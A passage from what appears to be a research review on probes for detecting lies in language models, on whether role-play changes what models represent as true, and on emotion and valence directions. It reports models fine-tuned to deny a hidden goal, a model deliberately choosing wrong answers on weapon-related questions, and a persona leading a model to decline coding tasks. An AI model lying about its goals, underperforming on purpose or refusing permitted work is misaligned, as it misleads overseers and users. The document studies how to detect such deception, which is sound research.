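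The wording of the instructions also matters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues compared about 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. They conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. The result would also make sense if each probe had learned part of its instruction's content.

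von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether probes respond to obedience. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is false but obeys it. Many of the eight earlier probes they examined strongly tracked compliance or how likely an answer was, instead of truth. The compliance they tracked was a sign of *honesty*, though, because honest answers usually follow instructions. This is a different confound from a direction that represents an order to lie.

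Better training data can overcome some of these failures. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In most, the model gives an honest or deceptive answer, a user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. Since either reply can be true or false, a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "yes".

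They then tested the probes on two fine-tuned models that denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording can't explain this, since the transcripts had the same structure. But the two models had different training, and the probe may have picked up other effects of that training. The result shows that the activations contain the information, but because the probe was a small neural network that read six layers, it doesn't show that a single direction from opposed instructions would find it.

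Censored models give false answers without a researcher instructing them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes probes as an effective way to detect these answers with little compute, though asking the model to classify its own answer was already a strong method.

### Establishing that a model deceived

All of these comparisons assume that the examples labelled as deception are deception. This is doubtful even for an incentive like the one in the factory scenario. A model may take the warning about fines as a hint from the prompt's author that it should hide the injury. The hint would then be an implicit instruction, much like the cues from which human subjects infer what a researcher wants. Some of the overlap between instructed and uninstructed deception would therefore be overlap between two kinds of instruction.

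Smith and colleagues describe a related problem with fictional scenarios. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Its answer included stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than trying to fool anyone. In another test, the model is told that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help the user build a biological weapon. A Gemma model often chose a wrong letter and then announced that it had done so deliberately, which would not deceive the user.

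A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its roles in the fictional scenarios when they told it to stop role-playing.

The labels can also be wrong because the answer key is wrong, in which case a model that answers correctly is labelled as lying. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check Liars' Bench answers to the biological weapon questions, and it disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies.

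Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid such doubts by keeping only lies in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore confirm only lies that existing methods can detect, and a probe that is accurate on those lies may be less accurate on lies that those methods miss.

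## Does a model told to play a character come to represent its beliefs as true?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so anyone building a lie detector has to assume something about what a model believes while it plays a character. Suppose a model playing a medieval physician says that bleeding will cure a patient's fever. It may represent this claim as false while stating it, or it may represent the claim as true for as long as it plays the part. The same uncertainty affects trait directions, but beliefs are easier to study than traits such as cruelty because researchers can choose claims whose truth they know.

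Sturgeon and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on this question, using historical characters. Prompting a model made it speak as the character but had little effect on what it represented as true. Heavier training had more effect. They conclude that "role-play is shallow", which fits short prompts better than long conversations.

### Separating what is true from what Darwin would say

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on 800 simple true statements and 800 false ones. Its raw score $s$ has no natural zero, so they rescaled it using the average scores of true and false statements:

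$$c = \frac{s - \mu_{\text{false}}}{\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}}$$

The probe scores a claim with $c = 0$ like a typical false statement and one with $c = 1$ like a typical true one.

They used 15 characters, of whom ten were historical figures such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie and five were types such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character they wrote 120 claims of every kind in this table, which gives Sturgeon and colleagues' examples for Darwin in 1882:

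| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false claim. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the claim about the aether, but not the one about the Sun, should move towards the true end of the scale.

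The researchers induced each character in four ways. The two lightest methods were a system prompt describing the character and a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character. The third was fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. The heaviest, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then trains it to reflect on itself as the character. For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment, which had become broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

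Two behavioural tests came from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in models. In both tests, the researchers insert a false claim as the model's own previous answer. In one, they reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and check whether the model defends the claim. In the other, they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim and check whether the model reasons from it.

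### How far the false claims moved

Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in 100% of its answers about who it was when given a system prompt, 98.4% after fine-tuning on in-character answers, and 50.4% with 32 biographical examples. A failure to adopt the character therefore cannot explain why prompting had so little effect on represented truth.

These are the main results for the trained Llama models:

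| Training | Movement of false claims towards true | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's score for false claims that the character would accept from about 0.38 to 0.43, while true claims that the character would accept scored 0.86. The starting score of 0.38 suggests that the probe already scored outdated science higher than plain falsehoods before any role-play.

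The three movements are not strictly comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader. That claim is partly a value judgement, so a higher score could reflect approval as well as belief. A fairer comparison would test every model on the same claims.

The size of character training's effect is also uncertain. The paper gives 0.124 both as how far accepted falsehoods moved and as the difference between accepted and rejected ones at layer 30. The original probe did not separate true from false statements in chat-formatted text at that layer, but it did at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92). The difference at layer 56 was 0.04 with the original probe, 0.201 with a probe retrained on the new model, and 0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. All three are positive,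 but the largest is almost ten times the smallest.

### Why a gap of 0.86 can be a small change

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a gap of +0.86 under system prompting, which looks much larger than anything in the table. It compares two changes:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{accepted}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the raw probe score relative to the model without a character. In the paper's layer 30 results, the system prompt lowered the score of accepted falsehoods by 0.91 and of rejected falsehoods by 1.88, so the gap is −0.91 + 1.88 = +0.97. The score of plainly true statements fell by 2.38. The prompt thus lowered the scores of every kind of claim, but those of the falsehoods the character would accept fell least. Much of the general fall may come from the added text and formatting rather than from a change in what the model represents as true.

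The gap is also measured in raw units, not on the 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, 32 biographical examples produced a raw gap of 1.18 but a rescaled gap of only 0.033 at the same layer. System prompting also produced a rescaled gap of 0.033, and the gap was positive for only nine of the 15 characters.

The effect is less clearly negligible for Llama. Without a character, accepted truths had an average raw score of +0.41 and rejected falsehoods −0.97, a distance of 1.38. A gap of 0.86 would be 62% of that distance. This comparison is rough because the scores may come from different layers or formats, but it is consistent with a moderate effect on claims from the character's own time.

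In Llama, the gap is not very specific to the character either. At layer 30, it was 0.88 with biographical examples about the right person, 0.67 with examples taken from the other characters, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. The wrong biographies produced most of the effect, which suggests that Llama was responding largely to a historical setting. In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

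### What defending a claim can reveal

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama defended 64.9% of the true claims that its character would accept, but only 14.2% of the false ones. When challenged about the aether, for example, the model playing Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist", and withdrew the claim. Darwin would have been equally willing to assert both kinds of claim, so the model's knowledge of what is true today seems to affect how firmly its character speaks. The gap between the two rates is better evidence that the model retains this knowledge than the low rate alone, because a real scientist might also back down on hearing that many experts disagree.

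A high defence rate is not good evidence of belief. The models with emergent misalignment defended false claims of every kind at high rates. These included claims about ordinary facts, which in Llama had moved by only 0.01 on the truth scale. The 56% in the table covers all these claims. Open Character Training rewards a model for staying in character, so it could make the model more likely to defend its claims without changing what it represents as true.

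A model can also reason from a claim without believing it, as people can. Slocum and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model used such facts in later tasks, including writing code for a smart oven. But it often gave them up when another model argued against them, and it represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

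Probe scores partly match behaviour on individual claims. In the models trained on in-character answers, the defence rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, and it was also based on scores from layer 30.

### When represented truth follows the role

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly tested statements that they placed in the user's message. Von Klinski and colleagues instead had three models write their own false answers while playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They placed each model's true and false answers under the same character prompt, so that a probe could not distinguish them by detecting the prompt.

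Their best probe was trained on examples that included instructions to answer wrongly. In Llama, it still ranked true answers above the character's false ones with an AUROC of 0.976. The facts that the default assistant would state therefore remain readable while the model plays someone who denies them. However, a probe trained on plain statements without chat formatting reached only 0.607. That probe was much like Sturgeon and colleagues' but was applied at a much earlier layer. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a false claim's score could move most of the way towards those of true claims without lowering the AUROC.

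Longer conversations can reverse the ranking. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B conversations in which the assistant claims to be conscious or describes the spiritual power of chakras. They then applied a probe to the activations at "yes" and "no" answers to factual questions. The probe's training data included examples in which the user asks for the opposite of every right answer, to keep it from tracking which answer was expected. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, the probe came to score false answers as more factual than true ones. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in one with 4 billion.

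The results probably differ partly because the conversations lasted several turns and the assistant had already argued for the claims, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims right after setting up a character. They put their statements in the user's message, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because scoring the statements as the assistant's own words gave similar results.

The reversals were temporary. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the answer represented as true switched with each change of speaker. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun, clearly presented as fiction, had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing. If so, what a model represents as true can change as part of playing a character, and finding such a change does not show that the model has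 stopped acting.

Playing a character can change what a model represents as true about the subject under discussion, at least while the model is playing the part. Calling role-play shallow is therefore too broad as a general claim, though it fairly describes the effect of a short prompt or a few hundred in-character answers on a model's general knowledge.

### Whether the character changes what the model does

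Even if its knowledge of facts stays the same, a model may make different choices in character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this with Personascope, which gives two scores from 0 to 1. One measures how firmly a model identifies as a character, including when a user tells it to drop the act. The other measures how far its answers to questions about harm and morality drift towards harmful ones. They induced Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in GPT-4.1:

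| Method | Identity | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The prompt "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| A prompt that also asks for every answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A model can thus take Voldemort's name and voice and still mostly answer as the assistant would. Three other prompts that asked the model to stay in character produced drifts of 0.56 to 0.66, so the large change in values depends on that request. This matters for the dispute about portrayal because a harmful answer cannot count as unrequested when the prompt asks for every answer in character. The drift of 0.18 when the prompt gave only the name is closer to an unrequested effect, although the name itself suggests how to behave.

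The fuller prompt had more effect than fine-tuning in this experiment, while Sturgeon and colleagues found the largest changes after heavier training. The measures differ, since a thorough performance scores well on Personascope, which does not measure activations. The results also depend on the model. The same kind of prompt scored 0.96 on identity in Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

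Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, studied the actions models chose within a story rather than their answers to moral questions. They stopped 40 stories partway through, had six models play the characters from that point, and identified 3,846 consequential decisions. At each decision, they also removed the character description and asked the same model what it would do. A judge sorted the actions by how assertive they were, from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception.

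The analysis covered the 2,824 decisions by characters who had passed interviews about their traits and relationships. GPT-5.5 acted within the range its character called for 86% of the time, but this figure overstates the effect of the description. In 69% of cases the model chose an equally forceful action without the description, and the description changed the action to one that fitted the character in only 17%. Across the six models, that share ranged from 7% to 18%. How well a character described its own traits in interviews hardly predicted how much the description changed its choices (correlations from −0.22 to +0.09).

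Zhang and colleagues point out that 7% to 18% is a lower bound. They removed the description at one decision but kept the earlier part of the story, which the model had written in character. The character could therefore still influence the supposedly neutral choice.

In experiments, prompts that assign a single trait, which are closer to those used for extraction, also change what models say about themselves more than how they act. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), such prompts reliably changed models' self-descriptions but had little consistent effect on their behavior in tasks measuring sycophancy and risk-taking. *ActTraitBench* (2026) found that self-descriptions matched the assigned trait more closely than decisions did in 12 of 14 models.

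At least one study has found that a role changed behaviour its prompt did not mention. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), giving a model the identity of a non-programmer led it to hedge and decline programming tasks. The finding was exploratory, and a comparably capable model from another family hardly changed.

### What follows for trait directions

For most traits, unchanged beliefs about the world are little evidence of whether a direction extracted using instructions captures an induced state or only a portrayal. A cruel person and a kind person can agree that the Earth orbits the Sun. Similarly, a prompt to be cruel could change how a model weighs another person's suffering without changing where any factual claim falls along the truth direction.

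Sturgeon and colleagues' data show that a truth probe can miss information in the activations. A separate probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing the falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject, and its direction was almost exactly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This probe may partly detect the difference between outdated science and invented errors, so it does not necessarily represent the character's endorsement. Either way, a change along its direction would barely affect the truth score, and a truth probe could also miss the features that carry a trait.

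The results matter more for traits that involve belief, especially deception. If a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer still represents the Earth as moving, a probe that compares its words with the assistant's knowledge will treat its sincere-sounding statements about astronomy much like lies. Von Klinski and colleagues want a detector to flag such answers because they can mislead a user, whatever the model's reason for giving them. A researcher looking for an intention to deceive would count the same flag as a false positive.

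The evidence on behaviour applies to traits more generally. The judge's filter in the usual recipe is similar to checking that a model playing Voldemort gives his name, or that a character passes an interview. Models can pass such checks while still making mostly the same choices.

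## Does a direction appear when the trait is not requested?

A prompt that asks for a trait cannot show what a model would represent without the request. Researchers studying emotion have weakened or removed the request by having models read about an emotion instead of writing about it, banning the emotion's name from the text, replacing the request with rewards and punishments, and changing a model's activations without changing its text. A direction that separates good from bad does appear without a request, but the evidence for specific emotions is much weaker. None of these experiments tested for a character trait such as cruelty.

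### Reading about an emotion and writing about it

A model writes a sad story because it was asked to, but it can read a sad passage without being asked for anything. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared vectors for 20 emotions extracted from writing and from reading. For the writing vectors, each model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong averaged the activations from the midpoint of each story. For the reading vectors, the model processed three ready-made passages per emotion, and Jeong used the activation at the last token.

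In all seven models that had both kinds of vector, the writing vectors were easier to tell apart, with a lower average cosine similarity to one another (0.44 against 0.60 in Mistral 7B Instruct, for example). This does not make them better emotion vectors, because the prompts for a sad story and an angry one contain different requests, and vectors that contained part of the request would also be easier to tell apart.

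Jeong's related explanation is that writing measures both a model's representation of an emotion and its ability to produce emotional text. This fits the results for Llama 3.2 3B, where instruction tuning made the writing vectors much more distinct (from 0.63 to 0.44) and the reading vectors only slightly more so (from 0.67 to 0.60). In Mistral 7B, instruction tuning changed neither.

The second paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), tests whether reading and writing arrange the emotions in the same way. For each set of vectors, Jeong calculated the distance between each pair of emotions, $1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)$, and compared the two lists of distances with a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

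The correlation between reading and writing was 0.091 in Mistral 7B and 0.355 in Llama 3.1 8B. Reading vectors from five model families correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92, probably in part because all the models read the same passages. The choice between reading and writing therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model.

The other comparisons in the same paper make this harder to interpret:

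| What was compared | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, both at 16-bit precision | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Writing with two sets of minor settings | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Writing at 16-bit and at 8-bit precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16-bit and writing at 8-bit precision | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The minor settings include the number of stories, the token and layer at which the researcher reads the activations, and the average subtracted from them. Changing these settings removed nearly all agreement between two sets of writing vectors. One of the two sets apparently used a single story per emotion, so its vectors may largely have represented those stories' plots. (The paper's text and figure give different precisions for this comparison. Only the figure's version, 16-bit for both sets, fits the numbers.)

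The reading and writing vectors also differed in how Jeong extracted them. The reading vectors came from the last token, at the layer that best separated the emotions, and Jeong subtracted the average over all emotions. The writing vectors came from the middle of the story, at the middle layer, and Jeong subtracted the average of neutral stories. The low correlations could come from these differences as well as from the request.

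The Mistral result is also unstable. Its reading vectors correlated at 0.091 with the writing vectors from the 16-bit model, but at 0.409 with those from the 8-bit model. Rounding a model's numbers does not change the request in the prompt, although it probably changes the stories the model writes. Estimating the effect of the request fairly would require repeating each extraction with new stories, to measure how closely the writing vectors from repeated runs match.

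Jeong's papers therefore show that reading and writing vectors are not interchangeable, but not that the request is what makes them different.

### Scenes that may not name the emotion

A researcher can also request an emotion but forbid the model to name it. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had models imagine a scene that would produce happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, and describe it without mentioning the emotion. They inserted the description into the conversation as something the model had said about itself before having it play a gambling game. The method resembles autobiographical recall in people, except that the model invents the event.

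It builds on *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, a 2023 study by Coda-Forno and colleagues. According to Ho and colleagues, that study induced anxiety directly and found more exploration and more bias in tasks such as the two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs.

In the newer experiment, the prompt still specified which emotion the scene should produce and how intense it should be. Sofroniew and colleagues also specified the emotion for the stories they had Claude write. Banning the emotion word prevents a vector from simply representing that word, but the scene is still a portrayal written on request.

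Ho and colleagues checked the induction by having six models rate the pleasantness and intensity of the emotion in their own scenes. The ratings roughly matched human ratings of these emotions, although two of the models, Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, did not clearly separate anger from sadness. The rating prompt asked about the emotion the text expressed, which a model could rate equally well in text written by someone else. The check therefore shows that the scenes conveyed the right emotions, but not that they put the models into any state.

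The game is better evidence because it has no obvious connection with the scene. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money overall, while the other two pay $50 per draw and make money overall. In a 2008 study, people in a happy mood learned to choose the good decks quickly, while sad people improved more gradually.

Ho and colleagues tested four models, each with three ways of keeping track of earlier rounds. On average, the induced emotions had no significant effect on how often the models chose the good decks. Each condition had 18 runs, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

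Anger affected some models' behaviour in particular set-ups. In one, Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier in the anger condition, a difference of 1.29 standard deviations (p = 0.0003). This result remains significant after correction for the 12 combinations of model and set-up. But in the same set-up, anger made GPT-oss-20b settle later, by 0.85 standard deviations. In a different set-up, anger made GPT-oss-20b recover less well from a bad start. None of these changes led consistently to better or worse choices later in the game.

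An unnamed emotion can therefore change behaviour that nobody asked the model to change. However, in the neutral condition the models played the game, apparently without an imagined scene, so some of the effect may come from having any vivid scene in the conversation. The opposite effects in different models also fit poorly with a shared state of anger, which should change behaviour in a recognisable way. Ho and colleagues did not measure activations, so their experiment cannot show whether the scenes produced a direction for anger.

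### Rewards and punishments in a maze

A model can also show emotion in response to events, without being asked to portray it. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites work in which Gemma 3 seemed increasingly frustrated and distressed as a user kept rejecting its answers. But a direction extracted from such a conversation could come from the model's frustrated language rather than an induced state.

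In *How's it going*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov tried to remove the emotional language as well. They trained several models to move through mazes made of emoji chosen for having no particular emotional associations. In one version, the model received +20 for reaching a ruler, −10 for reaching a card index, and −0.1 for each step along the neutral path, which was marked with receipts.

After training, they averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. The reward vector was the average for rewarded moves minus the average for all the others. If the punished and neutral moves count equally, this is

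$$v_{\text{reward}} = \bar a_{\text{reward}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar a_{\text{punishment}} + \bar a_{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

They built the punishment vector the same way. The labels came from what happened in the maze, and no prompt asked for happiness, distress or any other emotion.

Han and colleagues then tested the vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely and pointed in a similar direction to negative emotion concepts. Steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty and refuse more requests. It also made them backtrack excessively, repeatedly abandoning their line of reasoning and starting again. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

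Since the emoji could still have had some emotional meaning, Han and colleagues also extracted control vectors from models that had not been trained on the maze. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions were barely separated when projected onto these vectors, but clearly separated when projected onto vectors from the trained models. The effects also persisted when the researchers swapped which emoji brought the reward, so they cannot depend on an existing positive association with the ruler emoji.

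The trained models' vectors had similar steering effects in models that had not been trained on the maze. They also tracked whether such a model's answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. Maze training therefore seems to connect the emoji to a direction that the model already has. This is the best evidence that a direction related to emotion can appear when the emotion is not requested.

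What the direction represents is less clear. Feeling bad and failing at a task usually go together in human writing, so a direction for "this is going wrong" would also lie close to negative emotions. Such a direction would explain the words about failure, the uncertainty and the backtracking. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' guessing game, steering towards success made a model less likely to correct itself. This interpretation also fits Han and colleagues' term "functional welfare", which covers how well things are going for a system's goals.

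The conference version of the study, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), reports that the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of what to do, without rewards, so this result suggests that the direction mostly represents whether a move is right or wrong rather than the reward itself.

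The angle between the reward and punishment vectors is easy to overinterpret. Han and colleagues found them nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.85. But because each vector has the other condition's average subtracted from it, two unrelated conditions would not give a cosine of 0. If the reward, punishment and neutral averages were all equally far apart, with no tendency to lie on a line, the formula above would give

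$$\cos(v_{\text{reward}}, v_{\text{punishment}}) = \frac{-0.75}{1.5} = -0.5$$

A cosine of −0.85 is well beyond this. Han and colleagues also subtracted only the neutral average from each condition. Three equally distant averages would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions, so the finding does not depend on how they calculated the vectors.

Early results from a replication are mixed. In *functional-wellbeing*, davidafrica found a cosine of −0.86 in Qwen3-14B after it had learned the maze, compared with +0.15 early in its training. A Llama-3.1-8B run that did not learn the maze ended at +0.09, so the opposition may appear only once a model has learned the task. In Qwen3-4B, however, the cosine was −0.54, only slightly more negative than the −0.5 expected from three equally different outcomes. These figures come from the later layers. In the early layers, the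 cosine was strongly negative in every model because the reward and punishment emoji are different tokens.

The maze also has limits as a replacement for trait prompts, because it gives a direction for success or failure, and detecting cruelty requires a much more specific one. Researchers could reward cruel behaviour in a game, but the cruelty in the game would bring back the wording and subject matter that the emoji were meant to remove.

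### Steering behind unchanged text

Even in the maze, rewarded and punished moves involve different tokens. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) removed this difference by steering a model while keeping every word in its context the same, then tested whether the steering affected a later choice.

The experiment resembles tests in which animals come to prefer a place where they experienced something pleasant. A model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. On each visit, the prompt asks for a few sentences about its current experience. The researchers steer the model towards positive or negative valence during visits to one zone, but not during visits to the other. They then turn the steering off and have the model choose which zone to continue in.

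In the first design, the model wrote its descriptions under steering. Negative steering made one model write that a zone's silence felt like it was "crushing my chest". The model then tended to avoid that zone, but any reader of the description might also avoid it.

Berg and Kaiser used the model's KV cache to test whether the steering had left anything else behind. The cache stores information about earlier tokens so that attention can use it later. The same text produces a different cache if the model was steered while processing it. They compared the model's choice using the original cache with its choice after reprocessing the same text without steering. Steering affected the choice through the words themselves, and the original cache had an additional effect.

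The second design also removed steering from the writing. The model wrote all its descriptions normally. The researchers then had it process the finished text again, with steering only during the visits to one zone. They measured the model's preference as a margin $m$, the log probability of choosing the steered zone minus the log probability of choosing the other. The hidden effect is the change in this margin:

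$$\Delta m = m_{\text{steered cache}} - m_{\text{unsteered cache}}$$

In one conversation, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. This raised the odds in favour of the steered zone from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, though the model would have chosen that zone without steering. Across 160 conversations with OLMo-2-32B, the effect grew steadily with the strength of the steering and followed its sign. The text was identical with and without steering, so it cannot explain the effect.

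Berg and Kaiser tested seven open models. The effect was robust in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Size alone does not explain the exceptions, since the effect appeared in both smaller and equally large models. Gemma tended to avoid a steered zone regardless of the steering direction, which may have hidden any effect of valence.

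Several controls support the valence interpretation. Random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects, centred near zero. In the five models with a clear effect, directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had less effect than the valence direction. Steering could still have worked by making one zone's name more prominent, so that the model was more likely to repeat it. Berg and Kaiser therefore asked which zone the model would rather avoid. With this question, positive steering made every model that had shown the effect *less* likely to name the steered zone.

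With the answers to both questions combined, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. However, the result for Qwen3-32B came entirely from the question about avoidance, and Gemma's effect shrank at the highest doses. The effect in these two models may therefore be weak and harder to detect.

The effect seems to emerge during post-training. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B's training using the same conversations. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after supervised fine-tuning, and close to its final size after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The valence direction barely changed, with cosines above 0.995 between all stages. They conclude that DPO taught the model to act on a representation it already had.

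This is plausible, but the base model also responded little to the *visible* descriptions when choosing a zone. It may be bad at answering questions in a chat format, which would make the hidden effect small even if the model could act on valence in a more suitable task.

In a separate test, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove the steering from its next answer. It did so on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% with random directions. In one conversation, it denied having any experiences and used the tool in the same answer. It could also use a second tool to give itself positive steering, but it did not do so significantly more often than when there had been no steering. This test did not keep the text constant, so the model may have been responding to what it had written under negative steering.

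#### A vector from written feelings

Berg and Kaiser's vector comes from written portrayals rather than the model's own reactions, even though the models under study only read the portrayals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them as short first-person passages about four positive states, including contentment and relief, and four negative ones, including dread and frustration. In one positive passage, a doctor says that a shadow on a scan is nothing to worry about. The vector is the average activation on the positive passages minus the average on the negative ones, with the main directions of variation in neutral passages removed.

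A direction extracted from descriptions of human feelings changed the models' choices when the text gave no sign of those feelings. This is useful evidence for the view that portrayal and state share a representation. The literal compliance view has difficulty explaining the result, because the researchers did not ask the models to display the emotion, either when they extracted the direction or when they used it.

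But the researchers injected the valence themselves, so their experiment shows what a model does with an injected activation, but not whether ordinary events would produce the same condition. The maze provides some evidence on that question, but nobody has shown that the two directions are the same. As in other steering experiments, the injected vector could also work through a pathway the model seldom uses.

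#### Whose visit it was

If the steering put the model in a good or bad state, its effect on the model's choice of zone should depend on who made the visits. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model only while it processed her descriptions. The model then chose a zone for itself. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was 1.08 times as large as when the model made the visits. The ratio was 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. With other wordings of the question, it ranged from 0.64 to 1.22.

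When one conversation contained visits by both Maya and the model, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. Steering Maya's visits had 0.88 times the effect of steering the model's own visits in OLMo-2-32B and 0.80 times in Qwen2.5-32B. Maya's visits had more influence than the model's on its prediction of her choice. But steering also changed predictions about a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

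Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence attaches mainly to the zone, as a value available to anyone choosing. It is more like a good review of a hotel than a good mood. A mood should also affect tasks unrelated to the two zones, but they measured only choices between zones. Their result meets the functional definition's requirement of an unrequested change in later behaviour. It does not yet show the broad change across behaviours that would distinguish a state of the model from something the model has learned about a place.

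## Controls for extracting a trait direction

The experiments described so far either request a trait or remove the request. A stronger design would do both in one experiment, with the same model and measurements. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes a similar drug trial, in which Ross and colleagues gave people amphetamine, a sedative or a placebo. They paired each capsule with one of three kinds of information: a description of amphetamine's effects, a description of the sedative's effects, or no sign that the person had taken a drug. The nine combinations showed that a drug's effect depended on what people were told.

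The proposed design below applies the same idea to language models, with an instruction in place of the information and an event in place of the drug. The example is frustration because researchers already have an event that produces signs of it without their having to ask the model for any.

### Crossing the instruction with the event

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected each answer with a message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." A judge rated the frustration in the answers from 0 to 10. For Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and over 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or more. Fewer than 1% of conversations with models outside the Gemma and Gemini families scored that high. The experiment should therefore use a model that the event affects, although these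 ratings measure only frustrated language.

The neutral event uses the same puzzles, but the user replies "Noted. Please try again." When extracting a direction, the researcher inserts the same calm answers into both versions, so the two texts differ only in the user's replies. The researcher lets the model write its own answers when testing behaviour.

Each event then appears with three kinds of instruction: to show frustration, to hide it, or no instruction about it. Let $\mu_{i,E}$ and $\mu_{i,N}$ be the mean activations under instruction $i$ with the eliciting and the neutral event. The simplest contrast uses no instruction at all:

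$$v_{\text{event}} = \mu_{\text{none},E} - \mu_{\text{none},N}$$

The average effect of the event uses all six conditions:

$$\bar v_{\text{event}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i}\left(\mu_{i,E} - \mu_{i,N}\right), \qquad i \in \{\text{show}, \text{none}, \text{hide}\}$$

Both halves of each pair contain the same instruction, so its content cancels if the effects add up. The average effect of the instruction holds the event constant instead:

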